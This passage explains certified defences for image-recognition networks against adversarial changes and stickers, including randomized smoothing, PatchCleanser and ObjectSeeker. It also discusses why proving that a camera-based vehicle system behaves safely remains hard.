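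Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this makes the network much less accurate. In 2024 De Palma and colleagues reported a network of this kind that was right on 53% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and provably right on 35% under changes of up to eight brightness steps. The RobustBench leader is right on 94% of ordinary images and 74% of attacked ones, but the 74% is not proved and means only that the known attacks failed on those images.

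### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works on a network of any size because it never examines the weights. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the exact guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the typical size of the noise in each value, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. Then no alteration of overall length less than

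R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula follows from how much the distribution of noisy copies of the original image overlaps with that of the altered image. An alteration of length r shifts the distribution by r. Many of the same noisy images are still likely to occur, so the probability of the original answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

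With noise of 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and p at 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker who stays within that radius and changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image equally can move each by at most 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step.

A sticker is far outside this limit. If it covers 1% of the values and changes each by half the brightness range, the change has a length of 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19. A radius of 1.16 would allow a change that strong to only five values, less than two pixels. To extend the guarantee to the sticker at the same p, the developer would need noise of about 8, which is eight times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through it.

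The software also has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to get a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, certifying every frame this way would take three million network runs a second.

Accuracy has improved, at least for small changes. In 2019 the method could guarantee the right answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes of length 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with an image-generating model.

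### Masks against stickers

A guarantee against stickers has to limit the area an attacker can change, not the amount. PatchCleanser, published in 2022 by Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton, does this by covering parts of the image:

1. It covers the image with one mask at a time, from a set chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.
2. If the classifier gives the same answer every time, PatchCleanser returns that answer.
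3. If not, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. It returns a minority answer that survives all the second masks, and otherwise the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. One mask hides the patch, so the classifier gives the right answer under that mask, even when any second mask is added. The defense rejects a wrong minority answer because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right answer.

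On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the right answer against any square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. But it has to run the classifier dozens of times for each image. In a later paper, *PatchCURE*, Xiang and colleagues reported that the best patch defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an unprotected network, and offered designs that give up some protection for speed.

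A sticker that fills 2% of the picture at 20 metres fills 8% at 10 metres, so an approaching car would exceed the 2% limit and lose the guarantee. Cropping the picture to the sign doesn't help, because the sticker then fills a larger share of the picture from the start. The basic guarantee also assumes a single patch, while the 2017 stop sign had several stickers.

ObjectSeeker (2023), from the same group, extends the idea to object detectors. For each of many horizontal and vertical lines across the image, it masks everything on one side and runs the detector on what remains. If a patch hides a pedestrian, one of the masks may cover the patch and leave enough of the pedestrian visible for the detector to find. ObjectSeeker adds any such detection to the output. It reported a loss of only about one percentage point in ordinary performance, and two to six times as many guaranteed detections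 as earlier methods.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee is that the output will include a box on the object, though the box may cover only part of it. That may be enough to make a car brake. The guarantee does not extend to patches that create false objects, and because ObjectSeeker works by adding boxes, false ones are harder to remove.

No carmaker or robotaxi operator has publicly reported running a certified patch defence in its vehicles. One likely reason is the computation needed to run the camera network dozens of times. Another is that a company with lidar can get similar protection against a hidden obstacle from a separate checker.

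### No formula for a pedestrian

All these guarantees concern changes to an image whose correct label someone already knows. Developers would like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image. Stating that mathematically would require defining which of all possible grids of numbers show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers trained a network instead.

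ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds. Collins Aerospace contributed a similar network to VNN-COMP. The network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, and some of its properties require the estimate to lie in one range when certain sensor readings lie in another.

For a camera network, researchers usually prove a substitute:

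f(x + d) = f(x) for every d of size at most e,

where x is one particular photograph. This property doesn't mention pedestrians at all. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof guarantees that it will miss the pedestrian in every slightly altered version too.

The proof also doesn't cover new images. A developer who proves the property for 70% of a test set can expect it to hold for about 70% of similar images, but won't know which ones. The car would have to run the solver on each new frame to find out while driving, and the competition allowed 100 seconds per image for its CIFAR-100 classifiers.

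Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP covers every image a camera in a room could record if it moved slightly. In the examples given with the benchmark, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames, roughly 46,000 times as far.

### Proofs with a camera in the loop

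For a vehicle, the useful property to prove is about motion, such as that an aircraft stays on the taxiway or a car stops before it hits something. Engineers can define these outcomes exactly, but to prove them they also need to know which images the camera might record from each position, and that again requires the missing definition.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network, an image generator trained on pictures from a simulated aircraft's camera. The generator produces a picture of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent other variation in the scene. The researchers joined this generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The steering network normally receives a shrunken camera image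 of 128 greyscale pixels, but the combined network has only four inputs, few enough for existing solvers to handle.

The proof starts with a set of possible positions and headings. The solver bounds the steering commands that the combined network could give from any of them, and the equations of motion turn these commands into a slightly larger set of positions a moment later. The process then repeats. If the set never reaches the edge of the taxiway, the aircraft stays on it. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway and move towards the centre line.

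The bounds are a little too wide at each step, and the excess builds up. In 2024 Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak reduced the excess by treating several steps as one large network. They also applied their method to a car's emergency braking system with larger images, where the earlier method could not prove any starting state safe. VNN-COMP includes two problems from this line of work. In one, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and the solver must prove that a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true one. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

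These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. They don't apply if a real taxiway has a shadow or a puddle that never appears in those images. Katz and colleagues measured how many real images their generator could closely reproduce, but they did this on a sample, so the argument again rests partly on testing.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois works out how large an error in perception the steering can tolerate, proves that the vehicle stays safe within that limit, and tests how often the network stays within it. An engineer can inspect the limit and the proof without knowing anything about images. How often the network stays within the limit in ordinary driving is a statistical question that more test data can answer. More data can't answer it under attack, because the attacker is looking for the images on which the network exceeds the limit.

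The same difficulty affects the taxiway proof. A generator trained on ordinary pictures will not draw a taxiway with an optimised pattern painted on it. Researchers could train one that adds patterns, but the proof would then cover only the kinds of pattern they thought to include.
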